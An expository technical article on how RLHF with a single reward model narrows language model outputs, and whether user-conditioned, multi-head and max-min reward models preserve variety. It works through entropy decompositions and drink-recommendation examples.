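# User-conditioned and multi-head reward models: do they keep language model outputs varied?

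## How one reward model for everyone narrows a language model's answers

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way to train a language model that continues text to give answers people like. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns from those comparisons to score any answer. The language model then trains to produce answers with high scores. Usually a single reward model scores an answer the same way for everyone. User-conditioned and multi-head reward models can score the same answer differently for different people or groups. One hope is that this will keep answers more varied, because training against a single shared score tends to concentrate the model's probability on a few high-scoring answers. Short algebra explains most of this concentration, and it also applies to the newer designs.

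Take the prompt "Please suggest a drink", an example from Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*. A model can word a recommendation of coffee in a thousand ways, but for most purposes those are all one answer, and the recommendations of tea are another. An *output mode* is a cluster of this kind: answers that are alike in content or style and differ from other clusters. The *policy* is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers to a prompt. Entropy measures how evenly the policy spreads its probability. If mode i has probability p_i, then

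H = −Σ p_i log p_i

and exp(H) is the effective number of modes, meaning the number of equally common modes that would have the same entropy. A policy that recommends coffee and tea equally often has an effective number of 2. At 60% coffee and 40% tea the number is still 1.96, and a policy that only ever recommends coffee has 1. *Mode collapse* is the concentration of a trained model's probability on one or a few output modes. It comes in degrees.

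### From comparisons to a score

Each entry in a preference dataset contains a prompt, the answer a rater preferred, and the answer the rater rejected. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cautions that these labels are not ground truth the way labels in a mathematical dataset are. Raters work under instructions and time pressure, their culture influences their choices, and reasonable raters may disagree.

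To get from comparisons to scores, developers usually assume the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that a rater prefers answer y to answer y′ depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(y) − r(y′)), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t))

If two answers have equal rewards, each has a 50% chance of being preferred. The higher-reward answer wins 73% of comparisons when the gap is 1 and 88% when it is 2. Training makes the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimizing −log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)) over the dataset. If a share p of raters prefers y, and the reward model fits the data perfectly, the reward gap is log(p/(1 − p)). A 60% majority for coffee over tea therefore gives a gap of about 0.41.

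That gap is a faithful record of a mild majority. The trouble starts in the next step.

### The policy that training aims at

Reward training looks for the policy π that maximizes

E[r(y)] − β·KL(π‖π_ref)

Here π_ref is the reference model, the language model as it was before reward training, and KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the answers that the new policy gives. The penalty keeps the policy fluent and limits how far it can exploit mistakes in the reward model. The KL coefficient β sets its weight. (Part of the literature uses β for the inverse of this quantity, so that a *larger* β there means a weaker penalty.)

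The optimum has a closed form. At the best policy, moving a sliver of probability from one answer to another cannot raise the objective, so r(y) − β·log(π(y)/π_ref(y)) must have the same value for every answer. Rearranging gives

π(y) = π_ref(y)·exp(r(y)/β) / Z

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Dividing the expression for one answer by the expression for another removes Z:

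π(y)/π(y′) = [π_ref(y)/π_ref(y′)] · exp((r(y) − r(y′))/β)

So the odds between two answers after training equal their odds in the reference model multiplied by a factor that depends on the reward gap and β. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) drew two conclusions from this ratio in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*.

One reason a single reward model narrows a language model's answers is that linear gaps in reward become exponential gaps in probability. With a reward gap of 0.1 and β = 0.001, reportedly a common value, the better answer ends up e^100 (about 2.7 × 10^43) times as likely as the other. Because the target itself lacks variety, even a perfect optimizer with unlimited data would collapse.

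When two answers have equal rewards, the exponential factor is 1, so their odds stay where the reference model had them, whatever the value of β. An answer that the reference model rarely gives therefore stays rare relative to an equally good answer that it often gives. GX-Chen and colleagues trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, to output either "1" or "2" at random, with full reward for both. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one run ended up producing a single number, in most cases "1", which the model already favoured before training. This is more collapse than the formula implies, since "2" should have kept its original odds relative to "1". Training on a finite number of samples seems to cause further collapse.

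A KL penalty doesn't necessarily prevent this narrowing. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that if the reference model gives every answer some probability, the optimal policy under the penalty does too. But that probability can be as low as one in a million, and users will almost never see an answer that rare.

### Sixty per cent becomes ninety-eight

Putting the two steps together shows what happens to a divided population. Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment*, proved that if a share p of raters prefers y to the only alternative, the optimal policy satisfies

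π(y) ∝ π_ref(y)·p^(1/β)

The same holds for direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular shortcut that fits the policy to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose the reference model recommends coffee and tea equally often, 60% of raters prefer coffee, and β = 0.1. The raters' odds for coffee are 60 to 40, or 1.5, and the trained policy's odds are 1.5 to the tenth power, about 58, so the model recommends coffee about 98% of the time. The effective number of modes falls from 2 to 1.09. For an 80% majority, Slocum and colleagues put the majority's share of the answers at 99.9999%. They report that β typically lies between 0.01 and 0.1. At the lower end, the model gives the majority's answer 98% of the time even when the majority is only 51%. With no penalty, it would always give the majority's answer, as Xiao and colleagues point out.

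The penalty does little because, with only two answers, abandoning one adds less to the penalty than it gains in reward. Going from an even split to 98% coffee raises the expected reward by about 0.20. It also raises the KL divergence by 0.61, which adds a penalty of only 0.06 at β = 0.1. Even if the reference model had recommended tea, the minority's preference, 19 times out of 20, the trained model would still recommend coffee about 75% of the time.

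The policy reproduces the 60/40 split only when β = 1 and the reference model gives both answers equal probability. Developers don't train with β = 1 because a penalty that strong also limits the improvements they want.

There is some disagreement about which term of the objective causes the loss of variety. Slocum and colleagues attribute it to the KL term, which controls both how spread out the policy is and how close it stays to the reference model. They would rather weight the two separately. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the loss to maximizing expected reward and treats the penalty only as a counterweight. The ratio above is consistent with both accounts. The reward gap shifts probability toward the higher-scoring answer, β sets the size of the shift, and the reference model's own bias remains as a multiplier. In principle,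 then, changing the objective could restore variety without changing the single reward model, but tea drinkers would get the same more varied mixture as everyone else rather than tea.

### What one score makes of disagreement

The 60% in this example could mean that everyone is nearly indifferent and picks coffee six times out of ten, or that six people in ten always want coffee and the other four always want tea. If the dataset doesn't record who made each comparison, both populations produce the same data, the same reward gap and the same trained policy. The collapse makes the model monotonous but bothers hardly anyone in the indifferent population, whereas in the divided one, four people in ten get the wrong drink almost every time.

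Slocum and colleagues note that raters disagree on 37% of comparisons in HH-RLHF, a widely used preference dataset, and that much of this disagreement is thought to be random error. Where it is, favouring the majority is a sensible way to filter out noise. The case for giving people different rewards rests on the disagreement that would recur if the same people judged the same answers again.

In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term *hidden context* for anything that affects a rater's choice but is not an input to the reward model. In their example, most users of a college-admissions chatbot are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to mention it less. This harms the students who need the grant much more than it benefits the majority.

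They also proved that, with hidden context and more than two answers, a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, the average share of comparisons that an answer wins against the alternatives. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026) give a short version of the proof in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*. Setting the derivative of the training loss to zero for one answer makes its average predicted win rate equal its average actual win rate. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so a higher Borda count means a higher reward.

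A single reward model can favor an answer that few people rank first. If water is added to the menu, 45% of people might rank the drinks coffee, water, tea, while another 45% rank them tea, water, coffee, and the last 10% put water first and split evenly on the rest. Water then beats both coffee and tea in 55% of comparisons, while coffee and tea tie. The reward model therefore scores water highest, and with an even reference model and β = 0.1, the trained policy recommends it about 79% of the time.

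Halpern and colleagues describe a general tendency of Borda-style scoring to favor broadly acceptable answers over those that some people love and others dislike. Those polarizing answers distinguish one group of users from another. Before training the reward model, many developers lose still more information by replacing split votes with the majority's choice.

### How much of the narrowing comes from the reward

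The algebra describes an optimum, but actual models are trained in several stages. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) followed the open Olmo 3 models through those stages, sampling 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks and measuring how far apart the answers were in meaning. In the line of models that reasons step by step before answering, supervised fine-tuning (imitation of example answers, with no reward involved) removed 62% of the base model's variety, and DPO removed only another 4%. In the line that answers directly, fine-tuning removed 38% and DPO 23%. The effective number of distinct answers fell from about 3.4 to 1.8 overall. The final reinforcement learning stage changed little in either line, but it used automatically checkable rewards and no KL penalty, so it doesn't test the formula above. DPO is the closest test, and its effect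 clearly depends on how much variety the earlier stage leaves.

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, trace the narrowing back to the model's original training text. They conclude that fine-tuning reveals and amplifies preferences the model had already picked up there. They fine-tuned a base model on about a thousand general examples, including 30 metaphors on topics unrelated to the ones they would test. The model then showed a favourite comparison for four of five test topics. Adding a single example that compared time to a sandwich had no visible effect, and the most common answer was still that time is a river, in 48% of samples. The implausible comparison took hold only after five to seven repetitions.

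Current commercial models also tend to compare time to a river. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) asked 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI for a metaphor about time, 50 times each, and 80.5% of the answers used a river. Among answers that committed to one metaphor, the effective number of metaphors was 1.86. But people have compared time to a river since antiquity, and Schaeffer and colleagues had no trustworthy sample of human answers for comparison. Their figures show that the answers are concentrated, but not how much of that concentration comes from the models themselves.

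The multiplier π_ref in the optimal policy is therefore often lopsided before reward training begins, and a better reward can only reweight the probabilities that π_ref assigns. Reward training may still contribute to the narrowing.

In *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026) isolate the effect of a one-sided signal in a controlled experiment. They trained models toward one side of a cultural-value question, such as individualism over collectivism, and tested them on new questions. The trained side soon dominated the models' ordinary answers. The models also became worse at taking the other side when explicitly told to, and a weaker KL penalty made this loss larger. Their main problem was that they could no longer identify which answer matched the requested view, although a little extra training on that recognition task restored much of the ability. Developers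 therefore cannot count on a prompt to recover the minority's answers after a model has collapsed to one side.

The comparisons can also hide disagreement. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that the answers they preferred varied far more than the answers 21 models gave. In response to the message "I'm struggling with a loss", some people want a religious reply and others want a secular one. If every candidate answer is secular, raters can't express this difference and the reward model can't learn it. Asking one model for four answers that represent diverse values worked much better than sampling independently from 21 models.

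### Letting the reward depend on who is asking

If the data contain the disagreement, the proposal is to replace r(y) with r(y, z), where the user variable z represents the previously hidden preferences of the person asking. Coffee drinkers and tea drinkers then get separate scores, so neither group outvotes the other. But the optimal policy for each z is still exponential in the reward, proportional to π_ref(y)·exp(r(y, z)/β), and at a low β it can be as sharply peaked as the shared policy was. The model may then suggest both drinks across the population but only one to each person.

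Three families of design implement this idea. Mixtures of reward models and multi-head reward models learn several scoring functions, either as separate models or as separate outputs (reward heads) on a shared network. Each function represents a group, an attribute or a component of preference. User-conditioned reward models use a single scoring function that also takes the user variable as input, as a group label, a vector or text. Max-min aggregation learns a reward for each group but trains one policy for everybody, on the grounds that no single reward can represent groups with opposed preferences. It chooses the policy that gives the worst-served group the highest reward.

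## How to separate variety within users from variety between users

Suppose 60% of a chatbot's users like coffee and 40% like tea. A shared model might recommend coffee 60% of the time and tea 40% of the time, whoever asks. A personalized model might recommend only coffee to the coffee drinkers and only tea to the tea drinkers. Pooled across all users, the recommendations have the same 60/40 split in both cases, and so the same entropy. But only the shared model varies what it recommends to the same user.

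To separate variety within users from variety between users, we have to divide the entropy into two parts. Entropies from here on are in bits, so logarithms have base 2 and the effective number of modes is 2^H, where H is the entropy. The 60/40 split has an entropy of 0.97 bits.

### Splitting the entropy

Let Y be the answer to one particular prompt and Z the user variable, which in this section is a group label. Group z makes up a share w_z of the users and receives its answers from the conditional policy π(y|z). Weighting each conditional policy by its share of users gives the population mixture:

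π̄(y) = Σ_z w_z π(y|z)

Its entropy is −Σ_y π̄(y) log π̄(y). Replacing the π̄(y) in front of the logarithm with its definition gives

H(Y) = −Σ_z w_z Σ_y π(y|z) log π̄(y)

The logarithm of π̄(y) equals log π(y|z) minus log[π(y|z)/π̄(y)]. Putting that in splits the sum:

H(Y) = Σ_z w_z H(π(·|z)) + Σ_z w_z KL(π(·|z) ‖ π̄)

The average entropy of the conditional policies is the within-user variety, H(Y|Z). The average KL divergence from each conditional policy to the mixture is the between-user variety, which is also the mutual information of answer and user variable, I(Y;Z). So

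H(Y) = H(Y|Z) + I(Y;Z)

For the shared model above, the parts are 0.97 + 0. For the personalized model they are 0 + 0.97.

The between-user part is the weighted Jensen-Shannon divergence of the conditional policies, which is zero exactly when every group gets the same policy. In *Generalization of the Partitioning of Shannon Diversity*, Marcon, Scotti and colleagues (2014) explain how ecologists use the same decomposition, with species in place of answers and local communities in place of groups. Raising 2 to each entropy turns the sum into a product, so the effective number of species in a region is the effective number in a typical community times the effective number of communities. In their worked example, three overlapping communities have about 3.5 effective species overall and 2.8 within a typical community. That makes only 1.2 effective communities, because the three share most of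 their species. Shannon's entropy is also the only diversity index in the family they study whose between part, obtained by subtraction, is independent of the within part, which they give as a reason to prefer it for this purpose.

I(Y;Z) is easy to confuse with the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over all pairs of writers, which Thejaswi, Kulshreshta and Oettershagen (2026) use in *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* to measure the variety of a population. The divergence between two writers cannot exceed 1 bit, so the average is 1 bit for two writers with nothing in common and still 1 bit for eight, whereas I(Y;Z) rises from 1 bit to 3. Neither measure shows how varied each writer's own style is.

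### The ceiling on variety between users

Mutual information is symmetric, so I(Y;Z) also equals H(Z) − H(Z|Y), which is how much an answer reveals about the recipient's group. H(Z|Y) can't be negative, so I(Y;Z) is at most H(Z). With K groups, H(Z) is at most log₂ K, and equals it only if the groups are equally large.

If every conditional policy collapses to a single answer per prompt, H(Y|Z) is zero and the population's outputs have at most log₂ K bits of entropy, where K is the number of groups. With eight groups, the maximum is 3 bits, which requires a different answer from each group. The entropy is lower if two groups give the same answer, and zero if all eight do, as with a collapsed shared model. If the groups disagree on a quarter of prompts, the average is at most 0.75 bits per prompt.

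Adding users doesn't raise the ceiling, because K counts distinct conditional policies. If a million people are sorted into eight groups, the variety between users is still at most 3 bits. Giving each person a separate value of z would raise the ceiling to about 20 bits, but the model would approach it only if nearly all of them received different answers.

The two parts can also move in opposite directions. Qiu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens*, compared five model families' answers to 279 open-ended prompts across releases from 2024 to 2026, using 25 measures of how texts differ. They studied different models rather than different users of one model, but the same split applies, with models in place of users. Repeated answers from a single model grew more alike on 17 of the 22 measures that changed significantly, while answers from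 different models grew further apart on 14 of the 21 that did.

Measured variety also depends on what counts as a different answer. Qiu and colleagues scaled each measure so that 1 means different models differ no more than repeated answers from one model do, and 0 means they differ as much as randomly paired answers. The 18 models they tested score 0.905 on embedding similarity, a standard automatic measure of closeness in meaning, but 0.115 on how the answers open. How informative an entropy is therefore depends on how the output modes are defined. A later section covers how to estimate these quantities from samples.

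### Four answers and two groups

Suppose a prompt has four possible answers, a, b, c and d, and the reference model gives each a probability of 25%. Group A, with 60% of the users, assigns them rewards of 1, 0.8, 0 and 0, respectively. Group B, with the other 40%, assigns them rewards of 0, 0, 0.8 and 1.

A shared policy trained on the weighted average sees rewards of 0.60, 0.48, 0.32 and 0.40. With a uniform reference, the optimal-policy formula makes every policy proportional to exp(r/β). For group A at β = 0.1 the exponents are 10, 8, 0 and 0. That makes b about 0.135 times as likely as a, while c and d are each about 22,000 times less likely than a. The policies at β = 0.1 are:

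| | a | b | c | d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy for group A | 88.1% | 11.9% | 0.004% | 0.004% |
| Policy for group B | 0.004% | 0.004% | 11.9% | 88.1% |
| Population mixture | 52.8% | 7.2% | 4.8% | 35.2% |
| Shared policy | 66.8% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 9.0% |

Repeating the calculation for three values of β gives these entropies, in bits:

| β | Within users, H(Y\|Z) | Between users, I(Y;Z) | Mixture, H(Y) | Shared policy |
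|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.86 | 0.13 | 1.99 | 1.99 |
| 0.1 | 0.53 | 0.97 | 1.50 | 1.36 |
| 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.00 |

At β = 1, conditioning does not add to the population's total variety and only turns 0.13 bits of variety within users into variety between users.

At β = 0.1, a value in the range developers use, the conditional policies give the population more varied answers than a shared policy would (1.50 bits against 1.36). But each user gets much less variety, an effective 1.4 answers instead of the 2.6 the shared policy gives everyone.

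At β = 0.01, everyone in group A gets a and everyone in group B gets d. Answers across the population still have 0.97 bits of entropy, the most possible for two groups of this size when each gets a single answer, while the shared policy gives a to everybody. No user gets b or c any more, although each was worth 80% as much as the favourite to the people who liked it.

Entropy doesn't measure how well the answers suit people. At β = 0.1, the shared policy's average reward is 0.83 for group A and 0.12 for group B, while the conditional policies average 0.98 for both. Group B gets less varied answers under its conditional policy, but most of the lost variety came from answers it didn't want.

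### Why a personal reward can sharpen a policy

Conditioning the reward model on the group leaves each person with fewer answers, because part of the shared policy's variety comes from disagreement between the groups. Averaging over people who disagree shrinks the gaps between rewards. Group A puts a ahead of d by 1 and group B puts d ahead of a by 1, so in the weighted average a leads by only 0.2, and the shared policy still gives d to 9% of users at β = 0.1. Conditioning on the group restores the full gap of 1. Since the optimal policy weights answers exponentially by reward, it then rarely gives either group the answer that group ranks lower.

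The two-answer formula shows the same thing in terms of votes. If 60% of users are in a coffee group that chooses coffee 90% of the time, and the rest are in a tea group that chooses tea 90% of the time, coffee wins 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1 = 58% of all comparisons. At β = 0.1, the shared policy's odds for coffee are (58/42)^10, or about 25 to 1, so tea still turns up in about 4% of answers. For the coffee group alone, the odds are 9^10, or about 3.5 billion to 1, so a policy conditioned on that group would almost never offer tea.

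At β = 1, by contrast, the shared policy and the mixture of the two conditional policies both recommend coffee 58% of the time, so the population's variety is 0.98 bits in either case. Each user sees all of that variety under the shared policy but only 0.47 bits under the conditional policies, where the rest is variety between the groups.

The four-answer example uses a weighted average in place of the reward a Bradley-Terry model would learn from pooled comparisons, but the two differ. In the coffee example, each group's reward gap is log 9, or 2.20. The weighted average of the two opposed gaps is 0.44, while the pooled 58% gives a fitted gap of 0.32. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted reward ranks answers by their average utility if the variation from hidden context is independent and has the same distribution for every answer, and if that distribution meets a mild condition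 on its shape. They also proved that no method can always recover the average-utility ranking from comparisons alone.

In the four-answer example, the order happens to stay the same. If raters in each group follow the Bradley-Terry model and see every pair equally often, the fitted gaps are slightly smaller than the averaged ones, and the shared policy at β = 0.1 has 1.43 bits instead of 1.36. The linear shortcut therefore slightly understates the difference between the shared policy and the conditional policies, which have 0.53 bits.

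Real reward models can depart from this account in the other direction, by staying decisive where raters disagree. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, studied two datasets in which several people judged each pair of answers. They trained one reward model on aggregated helpfulness scores, on a scale from 1 to 5. It separated the two answers by an average of 1.57 points where raters agreed on a preference and 1.22 points where they disagreed. Models trained on every individual label were also about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones. Replacing split votes with the majority's choice would have this effect, since a 58% majority is then treated as unanimous. If the shared reward is already this decisive, conditioning on the user can't make it much more so. The shared policy is then worse than the algebra suggests, while the conditional policies are no better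 than it suggests.

### Equal β is a choice

All these comparisons hold β fixed, but a developer can change it. With a uniform reference over four answers, a policy's KL divergence from the reference is 2 bits minus its entropy, so two policies with the same divergence are equally varied.

In the four-answer example, raising β from 0.1 to about 0.37 for the conditional policies gives each of them 1.36 bits, the same as the shared policy. The mixture then has about 1.94 bits, and both groups earn an average reward of about 0.85. Group A does slightly better than under the shared policy, group B does about seven times as well, and neither loses variety. This is the best argument for conditioning as a way to keep answers varied. Conditioning sharpens each policy by default, but a weaker push toward the reward can undo the sharpening, and doing so gives up less reward when the reward fits the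 user.

The scale of the rewards matters for the same reason. Only the ratio r/β enters the optimal policy, so doubling someone's rewards has the same effect as halving β. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, shows that some people spread their scores from 0 to 100, while others keep to a narrow band. Raj fitted a separate slope and offset for each of 1,394 raters. This reduced the error in predicting their scores by 8.58% compared with a common slope, but didn't change the accuracy of predicting which answer they preferred. Because the offset cancels out of the policy but the slope doesn't, a personal reward model trained on raw scores could lead to a much narrower policy for someone who spreads their scores widely than for someone who ranks the answers identically but keeps to a narrow band.

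### When conditioning gives each user more variety

The result reverses when a group is indifferent. Suppose 60% of users prefer coffee by a gap of 1 and the other 40% have no preference. The average gap is 0.6, and at β = 0.1 the shared policy recommends coffee 99.75% of the time, so each user gets about 0.02 bits of variety. With conditional policies, the coffee drinkers get almost no variety, but the indifferent users keep an even split, so the average within-user variety is 0.40 bits. For any pair of answers, the average gap never exceeds the largest gap in any group, but it can easily exceed the smallest.

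A compromise answer can reverse the result, making the shared policy less varied than the conditional policy for every user. Suppose group A likes coffee and water equally, with a reward of 1 each, and group B likes tea and water equally, also with a reward of 1 each. Every other reward is zero. Water then averages 1, coffee 0.6 and tea 0.4. At β = 0.1, the shared policy recommends water 98% of the time and has 0.15 bits of entropy. Each conditional policy splits evenly between two drinks and has 1 bit of entropy. The shared policy favours water because both groups like it, even though each group likes its other drink just as much.

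The reference model can also change the outcome. If it recommends coffee 95% of the time, a moderate reward for tea may only bring the tea drinkers' policy to an even split, which makes it more varied than before. Conditioning therefore reduces variety within each group most reliably when groups have strong, opposed preferences and the reference model starts out balanced.

### Whether the groups are real

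The 90% agreement in the coffee group is as ambiguous as the 60% majority in the whole population. One member in ten might always want tea. That person would get coffee every time, so the group's reward would repeat the original problem on a smaller scale.

Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, prove that anonymous comparisons cannot separate variety within users from variety between users, and show that having the same people judge the same pair twice would help. The lasting part of the disagreement then shows up as the difference between how often two different people disagree and how often one person contradicts an earlier choice. With a 60/40 split, two random people disagree 48% of the time. Individuals would also contradict themselves 48% of the time if everyone chose with the same 60/40 odds, but never if everyone had a fixed favourite. Saravanan and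 colleagues also point out that a forced choice can hide people who have no preference, which only an option to abstain would reveal.

Repeat judgments are rare, but *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports some. Ten people compared pairs of chatbot answers to their own questions, then judged the same pairs again three days later. They preferred the same answer both times in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. This is the rate we would expect from someone who picks a favourite with 80% probability each time (0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68). The sample is tiny, and the calculation assumes that nobody switched to a tie. Still, reward training amplifies one person's 80% preference just as it does an 80% majority. Training with a reward model fitted perfectly to one person could therefore still remove answers that this person would choose one time in five.

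### What each quantity means for a user and for a society

A person notices within-user variety when they ask for another suggestion. It matters much more to someone with several preferences than to someone with one firm preference. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a paper on compact representations of users, names as an open problem how to keep a personalized model from settling on one narrow pattern when its user may have several plausible preferences. Unclear prompts also create this problem. Zhang, Wang and colleagues traced 20% to 22% of the disagreements they examined to prompts with more than one valid reading. The same person may want different readings at different times, and the model can't infer which one from a fixed user variable.

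A model with low output entropy can still show a user more than one view. *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* (2024) distinguishes variety across repeated answers from variety inside a single answer. If a model always replies by recommending coffee in the morning and tea at night, it has only one output mode, but the user sees both options in every answer.

People can see between-user variety only when they compare answers or when their answers accumulate in public. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) describes how AI help with writing may improve each person's text while making different people's texts more alike. Thejaswi and colleagues model one way this could happen. If all writers adapt toward the same fixed model, the differences between them shrink exponentially, whereas personalized models can preserve them. Writers may also conform more than is good for the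 group, because each gains clarity from the common style and ignores the value of a distinctive style to others. These findings come from mathematical analysis and simulations, not observations of real writers.

Between-user variety keeps minority answers in circulation, but it also makes answers reveal information about who received them. In the four-answer example at β = 0.1, I(Y;Z) is 0.970 bits out of a possible 0.971, so almost any answer identifies the recipient's group. This is harmless for drinks, but for a question about religion or politics, it means that people on each side hear almost only what their own side prefers, even though the population's answers as a whole look varied.

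## Mixtures of reward models and reward models with several heads

In the examples so far, someone already knew the groups and what each of them likes. A developer usually has only comparisons, often anonymous, and has to learn several reward functions from them. Training reward heads on a shared network takes less compute than training separate reward models. In the reward models studied in *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026), each head is one linear layer on top of a frozen 3-billion-parameter network, so an extra head adds almost no compute.

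### What a head can stand for

A head can represent a group, an attribute or an unnamed component of preference. Training a head for an attribute such as brevity usually requires ratings of that attribute. An unnamed component emerges during training, and someone has to work out afterwards what it responds to.

Attribute heads are the easiest to interpret, but they help only if the listed attributes can express a user's taste. Wang and colleagues tested ArmoRM, an existing reward model with attribute heads, on seven kinds of preference, including humour and scientific rigour. Adjusting the weights of its heads with 50 example comparisons raised its average accuracy by 0.63 percentage points, to 42.87%, which is worse than guessing. The fixed list of attributes may not be the only reason for this low accuracy, because ArmoRM uses a different base model from most of the other models tested.

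Having several heads does not by itself give different people different rewards. Many designs add the heads up:

r(x, y) = Σ_k w_k(x)·r_k(x, y)

Here x is the prompt, r_k is the score from head k, and a small network called a router sets the weights w_k. The right-hand side doesn't include the user, so everyone who sends the same prompt gets the same reward, and the optimal policy is as sharply peaked as for any other single reward. If the heads are linear, the mixture is exactly equivalent to one head. When head k computes θ_k·φ(y), where φ(y) is the network's internal description of the answer, the weighted sum is (Σ_k w_k θ_k)·φ(y), which is one head with averaged parameters. Different users get different rewards only if the weights depend on the user.

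The heads can still make separate predictions during training. Wang and colleagues use a loss from an earlier design, MiCRo, that averages the heads' predicted probabilities instead of their scores:

P(y preferred to y′) = Σ_k w_k·σ(r_k(y) − r_k(y′))

In the earlier example, 60% of users choose coffee nine times out of ten and the other 40% choose tea just as often. A model with one head per group, weighted 0.6 and 0.4, correctly predicts that coffee wins 58% of comparisons. But two identical heads, each with a reward gap of 0.32 in favour of coffee, also predict 58%. The loss on this pair is the same in both cases, so it doesn't favour heads that differ. Training the heads to differ requires either user labels or an extra term in the loss.

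### Sorting users by their choices

User labels help because they show which choices came from the same person, and someone who prefers coffee will keep choosing it. In their 2026 survey, Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, for linear rewards, one comparison per person is not enough to identify the whole mix of user types, but two are enough under mild conditions.

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, use such labels to learn one reward model per group, before training a single policy for whichever group it serves worst. Their clustering procedure is a form of expectation-maximization, a standard way to fit a model when nobody knows who belongs to which group. The developer chooses the number of groups and starts with that many reward models. The procedure then runs as follows:

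1. For each user and each reward model, multiply together the probabilities that the reward model gives to the user's recorded choices.
2. Assign the user to the reward model with the largest product.
3. Refit each reward model on the comparisons of its assigned users, with the usual Bradley-Terry loss.
4. Repeat until the procedure converges.

Because the probabilities of a user's choices are multiplied together, small differences between reward models grow with each comparison. Suppose one model gives each choice a probability of 60% and another gives each 50%. The first model's product is 1.44 times the second's after two comparisons and 38 times after 20. Assignments are therefore much less reliable for people who have made only a few comparisons. The starting models also have to differ, because identical ones would tie for every user.

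The assignment is "hard", meaning that each user belongs entirely to one group. This suits a population with clearly separate groups. But someone who wants short answers at work and long ones in the evening would still be assigned to one group, and the reward model would have to treat half of their choices as noise. The assignment step doesn't favour large groups, because the size of a group doesn't enter the product.

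Chakraborty and colleagues tested the procedure on users simulated by GPT-4, with 30 training users in each of two groups. On all three datasets, the procedure had placed every user in the right group after the fourth iteration. This was an easy test, since the groups were equally large, the users' preferences came from written instructions, and the developers knew there were two groups.

They also used simulated users to show how a single reward model fails a minority. In theory, the failure should get worse as the group shrinks. For two groups and linear rewards, they prove that the parameters of the pooled reward differ from a group's own by at least ε(1 − η)/(4D), where ε is the distance between the groups' preferences, η is the group's share of the population and D limits the size of the answers' feature vectors. The test accuracy of a single reward model follows this pattern:

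| Ratio of majority to minority users | Majority accuracy | Minority accuracy | Average of the two | Weighted by group size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1:1 | 0.668 | 0.704 | 0.686 | 0.686 |
| 2:1 | 0.728 | 0.488 | 0.608 | 0.648 |
| 6:1 | 0.724 | 0.452 | 0.588 | 0.685 |
| 10:1 | 0.716 | 0.42 | 0.568 | 0.689 |

Minority accuracy falls from 0.704 to 0.42, and most of the drop occurs by 2:1, where the reward model does slightly worse than guessing. The last column, calculated from the others, shows the overall accuracy a developer would see if the test users had the same group ratio as the training users. By that measure the 10:1 model looks as good as the 1:1 model, so overall accuracy can completely hide the failure on minority users.

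### Learning without user labels

If nobody recorded who made each comparison, a reward model can still measure disagreement without sorting raters into groups. In distributional preference learning, introduced by Siththaranjan and colleagues, the reward model gives each answer a distribution of scores, for example a mean and a variance, instead of a single score. Training adjusts the distributions so that a score drawn at random for y is higher than one drawn for y′ as often as raters prefer y to y′.

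A wide distribution is a sign that hidden context may matter for an answer. But the method doesn't supply separate rewards for coffee drinkers and tea drinkers, because both drinks could have wide distributions without any record that the people who like one dislike the other. Developers can use a low quantile of the distribution as the training reward to avoid answers that some people would find very bad, but this is still a single reward for everyone.

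Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment*, learn complete reward functions from anonymous votes. They avoid fixed groups because people who match on every recorded trait can still disagree sharply, and because preferences depend on context. Their ensemble consists of k reward functions r_1, …, r_k with weights α_1, …, α_k that add up to one. For any two answers, the ensemble's vote for y is the total weight of the reward functions that score it higher:

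p̂(x, y, y′) = Σ_j α_j·1[r_j(x, y) > r_j(x, y′)]

The bracket 1[…] equals 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Let p\*(x, y, y′) be the share of people who prefer y. The ensemble is ε-pairwise calibrated if

E[(p̂ − p\*)²] ≤ ε

where the average runs over prompts and over pairs of answers sampled from the base model. With a 60/40 split between coffee and tea, a coffee-first reward function with weight 0.6 and a tea-first one with weight 0.4 are perfectly calibrated. A single reward function can only vote 1 or 0, so its squared error is at least 0.16.

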